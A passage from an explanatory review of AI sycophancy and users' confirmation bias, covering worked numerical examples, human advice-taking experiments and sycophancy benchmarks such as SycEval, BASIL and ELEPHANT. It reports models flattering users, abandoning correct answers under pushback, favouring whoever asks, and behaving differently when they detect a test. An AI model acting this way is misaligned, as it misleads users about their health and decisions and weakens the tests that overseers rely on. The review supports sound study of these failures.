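Whether the two biases compound in this example depends on the measure. Their effects multiply if we measure the share of opposing facts that survive. If we treat the reader's weight as an uptake rate, 21% of opposing facts survive with neither bias. Either bias alone cuts that share by 23%, to 16%, and adding the other cuts it by another 23%, to 12.5%.

If the measure is net support, the effects of the two biases roughly add. Each bias alone moves the balance towards reflux by 1.46 facts, and both together move it by 2.81, slightly less than the sum of 2.93.

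When belief is measured as a probability, the two biases can seem either to reinforce each other or to partly cancel. Suppose each fact counted at full weight doubles or halves the odds. A man who starts at 50% for reflux ends up at 19% with neither bias, 39% with one and 62% with both. One bias adds 20 percentage points and both add 43, so they seem to reinforce each other slightly. A man who starts at 75% ends up at 41%, 66% and 83% under the same conditions. One bias adds 25 points and both add only 42, so they seem to partly cancel. Only the starting belief differs between the two examples. An experiment that measures belief in percentages could therefore find an interaction that comes only from where its participants started.

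The two biases together can also change a decision that neither would change alone. If the man goes to the doctor whenever the evidence seems to him to be against reflux, he still goes with either bias alone, but stays home with both.

Compounding can also mean growth over time, where a firmer belief draws more agreement from the adviser, which makes the belief firmer still. Neither example allows for this, because both hold the biases constant. Batista and Griffiths' sampling account involves none of these combinations, because it doesn't require the user to have confirmation bias.

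### Growth over many rounds

Suppose that the chatbot in the example becomes more biased as the man grows more confident, replacing 5% of objections when he sounds doubtful and 15% when he sounds convinced. He misreads 10% of objections throughout. With θ at 0.6, he perceives 51.3% of signals as contrary while he is doubtful, so his belief drifts towards the truth. Once he is convinced, the figure falls to 45.9% and his belief drifts away from the truth. The direction therefore depends on how sure he is when he starts. His own bias might grow as well. Rabin and Schrag held q constant for simplicity, but they thought it reasonable to expect more misreading from people with more extreme beliefs.

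Models seem to agree more with people who sound surer. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 debatable questions as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced..."), and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two language models graded the replies for sycophancy. Sycophancy rose at each step, but nearly all of the rise came between statements and beliefs. On the researchers' statistical scale, the estimate was −0.14 for statements, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions. A user who moves from believing to being convinced may therefore get little extra agreement.

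The questions in that experiment had no clear answers, so it could not show whether a user's certainty makes models less accurate. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions, wording the user's opinion in 21 ways. Stated confidence was among the strongest influences, and "I am not very sure that the answer is X" persuaded the models least, whether X was right or wrong. The most persuasive wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may have changed the task, since it attributes the opinion to the model too.

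Both experiments used single messages. They support one part of the loop, the effect of the user's certainty on the model's agreement, but they don't show that certainty grows over a conversation.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe the whole loop, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. Their title borrows a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion. On their account, a user brings a suspicion to a chatbot, which validates it fluently and confidently. Confirmation bias and a feeling of personal connection lead the user to accept the validation. The strengthened belief then stays in the conversation history or the chatbot's longer-term memory and shapes its later answers. They also suggest that some of the sycophancy models learn from human ratings may be the raters' own confirmation bias, which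 would give the two biases a common source.

To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot. They told the simulated user to be paranoid to varying degrees and gave the chatbot one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The user began by worrying that coworkers had deliberately left them out of a lunch. Each conversation lasted 10 turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in one speaker's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

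These results show that the two speakers influenced each other, but the simulation builds in much of what a test of the theory would have to establish. It assumes that a language model told to act paranoid responds to validation as a person would. Some of the chatbots were also told to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would do so. Because the same model played both speakers and rated them, any tendency it has to echo the previous message could raise both coefficients. No condition removed only the user's confirmation bias or only the chatbot's sycophancy, so the simulation can't show how the two biases combine.

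Paranoia doesn't necessarily grow when the user and chatbot influence each other. If the coefficients are in rating points, a one-point rise in the user's paranoia adds 0.45 points to the chatbot's reply, which then adds about 0.17 points to the user's paranoia. Whether paranoia builds up or fades depends on how strongly each speaker's paranoia carries over from turn to turn. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking and that much of their proposal is speculative.

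In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a loop grows. In their model, people estimate a quantity from their own noisy observations and the view of an AI, which learns from the people. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that person already believed, so they count the same evidence again every round. The group locks in a false belief if (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. Otherwise everyone converges on the truth.

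Trust of 1 means taking the other's stated belief at full strength, so with a single user, lock-in requires at least one side to trust the other's view more than its own. With 100 users sharing one AI, trust slightly above 0.1 on each side is enough, though Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust a group's members less as the group grows. The loop could therefore be weak within one conversation and still matter across a population whose opinions feed into the next model's training.

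Psychiatrists have taken up the two-way account, though with little evidence so far. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, use it to explain delusions linked to heavy chatbot use, but describe the evidence as media reports, individual case reports and early observational data. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, in which a person with psychosis passes delusions to someone without it. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, so the comparison may be "more figurative than accurate". This objection doesn't count against the two-way account itself, since a chatbot can strengthen a belief without holding it.

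### When the biases offset each other

Suppose the reader in the 30-fact example distrusts everything the AI tells him and halves the weight of every fact it mentions. With both biases present, net support for reflux falls from +0.7 to +0.35, so the sycophantic answer misleads him less. But with neither bias, net support goes from −2.1 to about −1.05, so a useful answer helps him less. A uniform discount weakens correct answers as well as misleading ones, and it never changes which diagnosis an answer favours.

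In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught its errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted too many wrong suggestions. The researchers measured these attitudes a week before the task rather than assigning them, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference. The AI's suggestions also did not depend on what participants already believed. Someone who is sceptical only when the AI disagrees with them is showing selective adherence, and would gain nothing from that scepticism.

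A reader who expects flattery can do better than one who discounts everything by giving little weight to agreement, which he would have heard anyway, and more to any objection the model still raises. If he reverses the biased reader's weights, counting supporting facts at 0.5 and opposing facts at 0.8, his totals from the sycophantic model are 2.0 for reflux and 4.0 against. The net of −2.0 is almost exactly what an unbiased reader would get from an impartial model.

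The same weights mislead him if the model is impartial and he is right. If 20 facts support his view and 10 oppose it, an unbiased reader would end up with net support of +2.1, but the suspicious reader would get only +0.65. He therefore needs to know how sycophantic his chatbot is. The same was true in the simulations with rational readers, where informed users had to infer the rate of sycophancy and were misled less often, but still sometimes.

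In Ghosh and colleagues' model, a user who knows about the flattery has a flattery gain near zero. The model multiplies this gain by the chatbot's echoing, so even a very sycophantic bot then has almost no effect. To test a bot for sycophancy, they propose that the user start several separate conversations from an undecided position, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the bot's evidence switches sides when the user's lean does, the bot may be sycophantic.

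The biases can also overlap without any suspicion on the reader's part. Suppose that a weight of 0.5 means the man accepts half of the opposing facts and dismisses the rest, while the model mentions a quarter of them. If what the model mentions is independent of what he accepts, he hears and accepts 12.5% of the facts. But a model that fits its answers to his view might leave out all the facts he would have dismissed. He would then accept everything it mentions, or 25% of the facts, and his own bias would remove nothing more. If the model instead mentioned only facts he dismisses, he would accept none of them. The two separate rates, 25% and 50%, are the same in all three cases.

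## Experiments on readers given fixed advice

The 30-fact example used invented weights of 0.8 for supporting facts and 0.5 for opposing ones. To measure what real readers do, experimenters fix the advice, either by writing it beforehand or by randomizing whether it agrees with the participant. If people then treat agreeing and disagreeing advice differently, a sycophantic adviser cannot be the reason.

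### How much the advice counts

Most studies of advice use a judge-adviser design. A participant, the judge, gives a first answer, sees someone else's answer, and then gives a final one. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and an AI says 60%. The weight is 0 if she stays at 40%, 1 if she adopts 60%, and 5/20, or 0.25, if she moves to 45%. When the answers are categories, such as reflux and angina, experimenters count how often people switch.

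The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer and unstable when the two are close, so it fails with an adviser that moves towards the judge. It also records only the judge's best guess. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, a paper on how advice makes people overconfident, points out that a good adviser who largely agrees with someone hardly changes that person's estimate or its accuracy. The researchers therefore measured how people changed the probabilities they gave to every possible answer. If a chatbot agrees with the man that he has reflux, his diagnosis stays the same, but he may become sure enough of it to skip the doctor.

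### Distant advice

In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave less weight to advice very close to or very far from their own estimate than to advice in between. Earlier research had suggested that the weight simply falls with distance. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* reports the same curve, and adds that the absolute change in people's estimates kept growing with distance. This can happen even when the weight falls. For example, advice 10 points away with a weight of 0.4 would move an estimate by 4 points, while advice 40 points away with a weight of 0.2 would move it by 8.

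Advice close to a person's own answer mainly makes them more confident in that answer, an effect Schultze and colleagues call social validation. The gain in confidence shrinks as the advice gets further from their answer, and eventually disappears.

Discounting advice that is far from one's own estimate can be reasonable. Someone who has paced out a room and got about 4 metres should trust an adviser who says 4.3 more than one who says 40, because an answer of 40 is evidence that the adviser is careless. This makes it hard to separate confirmation bias from sensible judgment about the source in experiments with numerical estimates.

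People can also move towards advice that they rate poorly. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug company stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers set the AI's ranking in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. People who started further from that ranking moved further towards it, yet judged the advice less correct. Some of the extra movement is arithmetic, since a person who already shares the AI's ranking cannot move any closer.

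### False confirmation

People tend to keep a wrong first judgment when wrong advice agrees with it. Rosenbacke called this false confirmation in a study where doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of the doctors revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study.

Even a doctor who weighs evidence perfectly would keep a wrong diagnosis if an apparently independent source supported it, so false confirmation can mislead unbiased readers too. The harm occurs when the doctor and the adviser make the same error. With an impartial adviser, this happens by chance or because the same cases are hard for both, and it happens more often when the adviser is sycophantic.

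In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers add a bias of their own by giving extra weight to advice that agrees with them. They asked 28 pathology experts, most of whom had at least 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again with an AI's estimate. The AI was a real image model with real errors, but it was impartial in the sense used here because it gave everyone the same estimate for an image.

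Rosbach and colleagues first looked at cases where the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. For each extra point of distance between the AI and an expert's first estimate, the final estimate lay 0.61 points further from the AI. An expert who gave all advice a constant weight of 0.39 would also keep 61% of any gap, so this slope alone is not evidence of bias.

The researchers recognised this problem and ran a second analysis, which modelled the final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. In all the cases, both of the expert's estimates had been wrong by more than five points.

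| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that agreement from the AI triggered confirmation bias. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the comparison has weaknesses. The study counted close cases only if the AI's estimate was also wrong and all three estimates erred in the same direction. It set no such condition for distant cases, so the two groups differ in more than distance. When the AI's and the expert's numbers are nearly the same, it is hard to tell statistically which one the final estimate followed. Experts may well also feel surer about images that are easy to read, and two estimates tend to agree on such images.

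A simpler measure showed a smaller difference. The researchers divided the distance the expert had moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. The average was 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. Because this measure ignores the direction of movement, random variation inflates it most when the advice is close. Suppose an expert who first said 40% would have said 42% on a second look, regardless of the AI's advice. The measure would be 0.5 if the AI's estimate were 44%, but 0.05 if it were 80%, even though the AI had no influence in either case.

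Rosbach and colleagues also gave the experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. They expected the time pressure to increase confirmation bias, but the link between distance and adoption weakened, with the slope falling from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that automation bias becomes dominant when people are rushed. A plainer explanation comes from the constant-weight reading, in which the weight on the AI rose from 0.35 to 0.44. The simpler measure also rose, from 0.49 to 0.55 over all images. Hurried experts relied more on the AI, and the weaker slope may reflect the same change.

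*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) studied choices between categories. Mental health professionals and students read a description of a patient, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then saw a mock AI recommendation on triage, the decision about what care a patient needs and how soon. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis. Psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match their diagnosis.

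A higher acceptance rate doesn't show that matching advice influenced people more, because those who "accept" a recommendation that matches their diagnosis may simply be repeating what they already thought. Higher trust can also be reasonable, since a psychologist whose diagnoses are usually right has some grounds for thinking that an AI that disagrees with her is wrong. The finding still matters for sycophancy, because if matching a professional's view makes an AI seem more trustworthy, a sycophantic AI can gain trust without being more accurate.

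### Strong and weak opinions

A question with two possible answers makes it easier to say what an unbiased reader would do. In *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others' Opinion Strength*, Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of houses and asked whether each asking price was above or below a given figure. Participants bet between 1 and 60 cents on each answer. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw what they believed were another participant's answer and bet, and could then change their own bet but not their answer. A script generated the other participant's responses, which agreed with the real participant's answer half the time.

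The 31 participants in the main analysis raised their bets by 7.94 cents on average after their partner agreed with them and lowered them by 3.57 cents after their partner disagreed. When they saw no response from the partner, their bets hardly changed. Starting bets averaged about 32 cents, so participants could lower their bets by roughly as much as they could raise them.

An unbiased reader's confidence should fall at least as much after disagreement as it rises after agreement. Suppose someone is 60% sure of her answer and thinks her partner is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises her confidence by 18 points, to 78%, and disagreement lowers it by 21 points, to 39%. Doubts about a partner's competence can justify discounting distant estimates, but they can't justify discounting disagreement here, because only the partner's average accuracy matters on a single two-way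 question. However, a bet is only a rough measure of belief, and people may be slower to lower a bet than to lose confidence.

Kappes and colleagues were more interested in the partner's certainty. When the partner agreed, participants tended to bet more if the partner had bet more (partial correlation 0.26, controlling for the participant's own first bet). When the partner disagreed, the correlation was 0.05, not distinguishable from zero. Participants remembered the partner's bets equally well in both cases, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that people assume a contrary opinion is wrong and so disregard how strongly the other person holds it. An earlier version with 17 people showed the same pattern.

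Imitation could explain part of the result, if people drift towards whatever number they have just seen. When the partner agrees, a high bet would lead people to bet more both because it is strong evidence and because they imitate the high number. When the partner disagrees, the evidence is a reason to bet less, but imitation would still lead them to bet more. The two effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even in people who had taken the strength of the objection into account. The brain scans do not settle the matter, because activity in one region of the frontal cortex followed the partner's bet only after agreement, while activity in a neighbouring region followed it in both cases.

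If the researchers' interpretation is right and extends to chatbots, the wording of an objection might matter less than sycophancy researchers assume. Softening "this could be your heart" to "it might be worth mentioning to a doctor" would make little difference to a reader who ignores the strength of objections, while the model's confident agreement would still have its full effect. But participants in this experiment could not change their answers, a design Kappes and colleagues chose because commitment strengthens confirmation bias. They cite an earlier study that found no such bias when people could reverse their judgments and saw the new evidence for themselves instead of receiving another person's opinion.

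Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did let people change their answers, over 648 trials. They used automation bias to explain why people often switched answers after the advice contradicted them, and confirmation bias to explain the lopsided changes in confidence.

Confidence figures are harder to interpret when people change their diagnosis, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the trials in which people kept their first one. The gap between confirmation and contradiction was just as large, at 1.08 points. However, this check leaves out everyone whom the contradiction persuaded to switch. The people who remain are those it affected least, so their small loss of confidence doesn't show how much contradiction affects readers in general.

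The researchers also count decision times as evidence of bias. People took 6.0 seconds on average to decide after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. But an unbiased reader would also need longer to reconsider a choice than to repeat it.

The experiment doesn't firmly establish automation bias either, because these participants had few good reasons to doubt the advice. They were laypeople choosing between three diagnoses that the researchers had picked to be plausible. The AI also gave two or three sentences linking its diagnosis to the symptoms, and some participants may have switched because the argument was good. Since no option counted as correct, the experiment cannot separate those who were right to switch from those who merely deferred to the AI.

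The participants came mostly from the researchers' extended personal networks, and 85% were under 35. Sixteen were recruited at an event in return for a slice of pizza. Participants also judged invented patients rather than their own symptoms. Someone with chest pain might hold on to a reassuring diagnosis more firmly, or take a warning seriously more quickly.

### When other evidence contradicts the advice

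A proper test for automation bias has to give people a reason to doubt the advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that did this. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow.

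The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. The lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and was called El Amrani for others. El Amrani is a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. The comparisons by surname include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

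| Experiment | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. In the first two combined, the odds of following the score were 1.07 times as high when it came from an algorithm as when it came from a consultant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.48. In the third, they were 0.54 times as high, so the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. At least 87% of participants in every group overrode the score, despite its advertised accuracy.

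The second experiment provides thin evidence of selective adherence. Following the score, 47 of 383 participants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname, and 35 of 409 dismissed the teacher with the Dutch surname. The odds of dismissal were 1.50 times as high for the teacher with the Moroccan surname, but the confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 2.40, and the result is significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname 12.9% of the time and the teacher with the Dutch surname 6.2% of the time. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it, the rates were 11.6% and 10.6%. This gap between the two groups could be due to chance, but the experiment offers little evidence of selective adherence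 to algorithms in particular.

The surname effect may not involve the advice at all, because some participants might have been more willing to dismiss a teacher called El Amrani whatever her score was. The experiments could not detect this because they had no group that saw the surname and the written evaluation without a score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also assumed that participants held the stereotype instead of measuring what each one believed.

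In the third experiment, the surname effect reversed. The odds of dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher were 0.57 times as high when she had the Moroccan surname (interval 0.35 to 0.91). The researchers surveyed the civil servants in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of them of foreign descent. A third of participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of algorithms in government.

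Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials alert to both algorithms and discrimination. One result supports the part about algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% the consultants', a difference that chance could easily produce. The study had no similar check on the surname effect. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair, particularly because a government panel surveyed them.

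Field data from the United States suggest selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of criminal cases in Kentucky, where judges overrode low risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. But researchers cannot tell from court records whether the cases differed in other ways that the judges could see.

Readers do accept mistaken advice when rejecting it takes work. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an AI error corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. In the Dutch experiments, by contrast, the contradicting evaluation appeared beside the score, and ignoring the score took no effort. The case of the man with chest pain is closer to the emissions task. If his chatbot doesn't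 mention the heart, nothing on the screen contradicts it, and he would have to look for the objection himself.

### An adviser that adapts

Fixed advice shows how people respond to agreement and to disagreement. To predict what happens with a sycophantic model, one also has to know how often it disagrees. Suppose 100 people answer a question with two options and 70 are right at first. An impartial AI is right 80% of the time. A sycophantic one agrees with the user half the time regardless, and otherwise gives the same verdict as the impartial AI. Borrowing the switching rates that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found, 45.7% after contradiction and 1.2% after confirmation, gives these results:

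| | Impartial AI | Sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that the AI contradicts | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Correction rate | 37% | 19% |
| Damage rate | 10% | 6% |
| Right answers at the end | 74 | 72 |

The sycophantic AI halves the correction rate, but it also talks fewer people out of right answers, so the overall loss of accuracy is small. The loss would be larger if more people started out wrong or if the impartial AI were more accurate.

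The calculation assumes that people would switch at the same rates whichever AI they used. When advice is fixed, people receive objections at random. A sycophantic model might instead raise objections mainly with people who sound unsure, and they may be the most likely to switch. It would then correct more people than the table suggests, but the people most committed to a wrong answer would receive no objections.

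A live model can also fit its arguments to the reader. Rahman and colleagues tested this by varying whether the AI framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values, while keeping its recommended ranking, its evidence and the order of its argument the same. Of the participants who received tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who did not. The tailored group did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy. An uptake rate measured with one standard text could therefore be far too low for a model that tailors its objections. Tailoring could also make a model's agreement more persuasive, but this experiment did not test that because the AI's position never depended on the participant's.

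Fixed advice also can't change when the reader pushes back, whereas a live model may give in and withdraw an objection it raised at the start. Most of these experiments ended after a single piece of advice.

Finally, an adviser's agreement is stronger evidence when its advice is fixed. Participants in these experiments had reason to think that the adviser had reached its answer independently of theirs, so it was reasonable for them to grow more confident when it agreed. Agreement from a sycophantic chatbot is much weaker evidence because the chatbot would have agreed anyway, so the same rise in confidence can be a mistake.

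## Tests of models without a human reader

To test a model without a human reader, researchers write the user's messages in advance, send them to the model and score the replies. This lets them change the user's stated view while keeping everything else the same. Most published sycophancy scores come from such tests, but the criteria for a sycophantic reply differ between tests.

### What the scripts measure

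One common test is the paired prompt, which asks the same question with and without a stated view. For example, adding "I think it's reflux" might change the model's answer from heart disease to reflux. Perez and colleagues built an early test of this kind from political and philosophical opinions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still uses it, with a language model judging whether each reply matches the user's stated views. The test detects changed verdicts, but it would detect a missing objection only if the grader compared the contents of the two replies.

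SycophancyEval, the test set that Sharma and colleagues introduced, includes another script, which challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?" The score records whether the model gives up the right answer, so it too concerns the verdict. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a benchmark called SYCON Bench, which keeps up the pressure for several turns and records how soon and how often the model changes position. Within each model family, larger models were less sycophantic, by up to 81.4%. But according to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Perez and colleagues had earlier found that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often on opinion questions.

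A tester can also submit one quarrel twice, told first by one flatmate and then by the other. If the model blames the absent flatmate each time, its verdict depends on who is asking. The tester can detect this without knowing who was right. Submitting only one side is less informative, because a model that is lenient with everybody would score as badly as one that favours the person asking. For example, ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, includes posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be at fault, and *SyPS* (2026) counts a verdict of "not at fault" on these posts as sycophantic.

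Besides verdicts, ELEPHANT scores whether advice validates the user's feelings, is indirect, and accepts the user's framing (*No Matter Who You Are*, 2026). Validation is mostly a matter of tone, and indirectness can make an objection less clear without removing it. The framing score comes closest to detecting omission, because a reply that ranks antacids has accepted the man's assumption that he has reflux. But it is a single yes-or-no label, so it can't show how many of the four facts against reflux the reply leaves out.

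SycophancyEval also has scripts in which the user asks for comments on a poem or an argument and claims to like or dislike it. The grader judges how positive the comments are, which mainly captures tone. The positivity score would rise if a model dropped its criticisms of a poem, but also if it kept them all and praised the poem more warmly.

### What SycEval's 58% means

The 58.2% sycophancy rate mentioned earlier comes from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested three 2024 models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) by challenging their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The rate includes every change of answer in the direction of the challenge. In 43.5% of cases the model went from a wrong answer to a right one, and in 14.7% it went from right to wrong.

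The smaller figure, 14.7%, is the relevant one for harm, but it understates how often the models gave up right answers, because both figures are shares of all cases, including those that began with a wrong answer. At least 43.5% of cases began with a wrong answer, so at most 56.5% began with a right one. The models therefore gave up at least 14.7/56.5, or 26%, of their right answers under pressure.

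A model that never changed its answer would avoid this damage but would also reject valid corrections. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore tests both whether models accept correct suggestions and whether they resist wrong ones.

Small details of the script also affect the result. Fanous and colleagues found more agreement when the user's view came in the first message than when it came after the model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) traced most of that gap to whether the script named a particular answer, not to the timing. Moving an instruction about the output format changed how often models gave in. The models gave in at every strength of pressure, so the behaviour is real, but these details can change which of two models looks worse.

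### Scores for newer models

Newer results vary widely with the task. In *Why LLMs Give In*, the overall sycophancy rate on medical questions was 4.65%. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested models as tutors for students with misconceptions and found rates from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry. Au Yeung and colleagues report that on EchoBench, which pairs medical images with biased user comments, even the best proprietary model was sycophantic about 46% of the time. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the questions and the pressure differ between tests. In *Why LLMs Give In*, a typical difference between questions changed the odds of sycophancy about 67-fold, while a typical difference between models changed them about threefold.

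*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares recent models on the same scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high sycophancy scores. Replies tended to be more sycophantic when the conflict was in the user's personal life than when it was at work. Ten language models scored the replies. Each gave consistent ratings across the six items of the scale, but people might have rated the replies differently.

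Automated graders are a weak point in several of these tests. In economics, the tutoring benchmark found sycophancy in 16.9% of replies, but its graders disagreed on 15.2%. They disagreed most about replies that mixed empathy, hedging, partial concession and correction. A model that softens an objection to spare the user's feelings will often produce this kind of reply.

Developers publish less detail on sycophancy. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging or moralising. A model that disparages every idea is no better than a sycophantic one at helping the user tell which ideas are bad.

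Newer models may also recognise a scripted user. In simulated coding tasks described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also found more of this awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, though it has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Neither result concerns sycophancy, but if a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test would underestimate its sycophancy.

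### Flattery or evidence

A model that moves towards a user's view may be treating that view as evidence. In *Why LLMs Give In*, the odds of sycophancy over several turns were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. The physicians in the script were wrong, but giving some weight to medical training isn't necessarily sycophantic.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the two by asking a model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. In one, nobody offers an opinion. In another, a third person, identified only by a common first name, believes the outcome will occur. In the last, the user believes it. The method measures each shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

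user-specific shift = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the third person's opinion

For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion shifted the log-odds by 0.398. A third person's opinion shifted them by 0.323, which leaves 0.075 specific to the user. If the model had started at 50%, the third person's opinion would have moved it to 58.0% and the user's to 59.8%. A simple before-and-after test would count the whole rise of almost ten points as sycophancy, while BASIL counts less than two. For the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the shift was much larger, 1.16, and nearly all of it was specific to the user.

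The subtraction assumes that the user's opinion deserves the same weight as a stranger's. The man with chest pain has felt his own symptoms, so his opinion may deserve more, which could justify part of the user-specific shift. Atwell and colleagues also note that quoting one outside opinion may hint at what the user thinks. Part of the 0.323 would then be sycophancy too, and the subtraction would understate the total.

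BASIL also measures whether the user's opinion makes a model less consistent with Bayes' rule. The researchers ask for the model's prior probability and its likelihoods for a piece of evidence, calculate the posterior that follows from them, and compare it with the posterior the model gives. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, agreeing with the user necessarily increased its error, because it raised an estimate that was already too high. When a model had underreacted, agreeing with the user usually brought it closer to the calculated value. But the calculation doesn't include the user's opinion as evidence, so even a justified response to that opinion counts as an error.

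### Memory and personal context

Most tests with scripted users give the model no information about the user, whereas real chatbots often keep past conversations or a user profile. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study from MIT and Penn State, tested how this information affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models descriptions of ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

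The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile based on those conversations. GPT-4o graded the replies and counted one as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority label of three human graders 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
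|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

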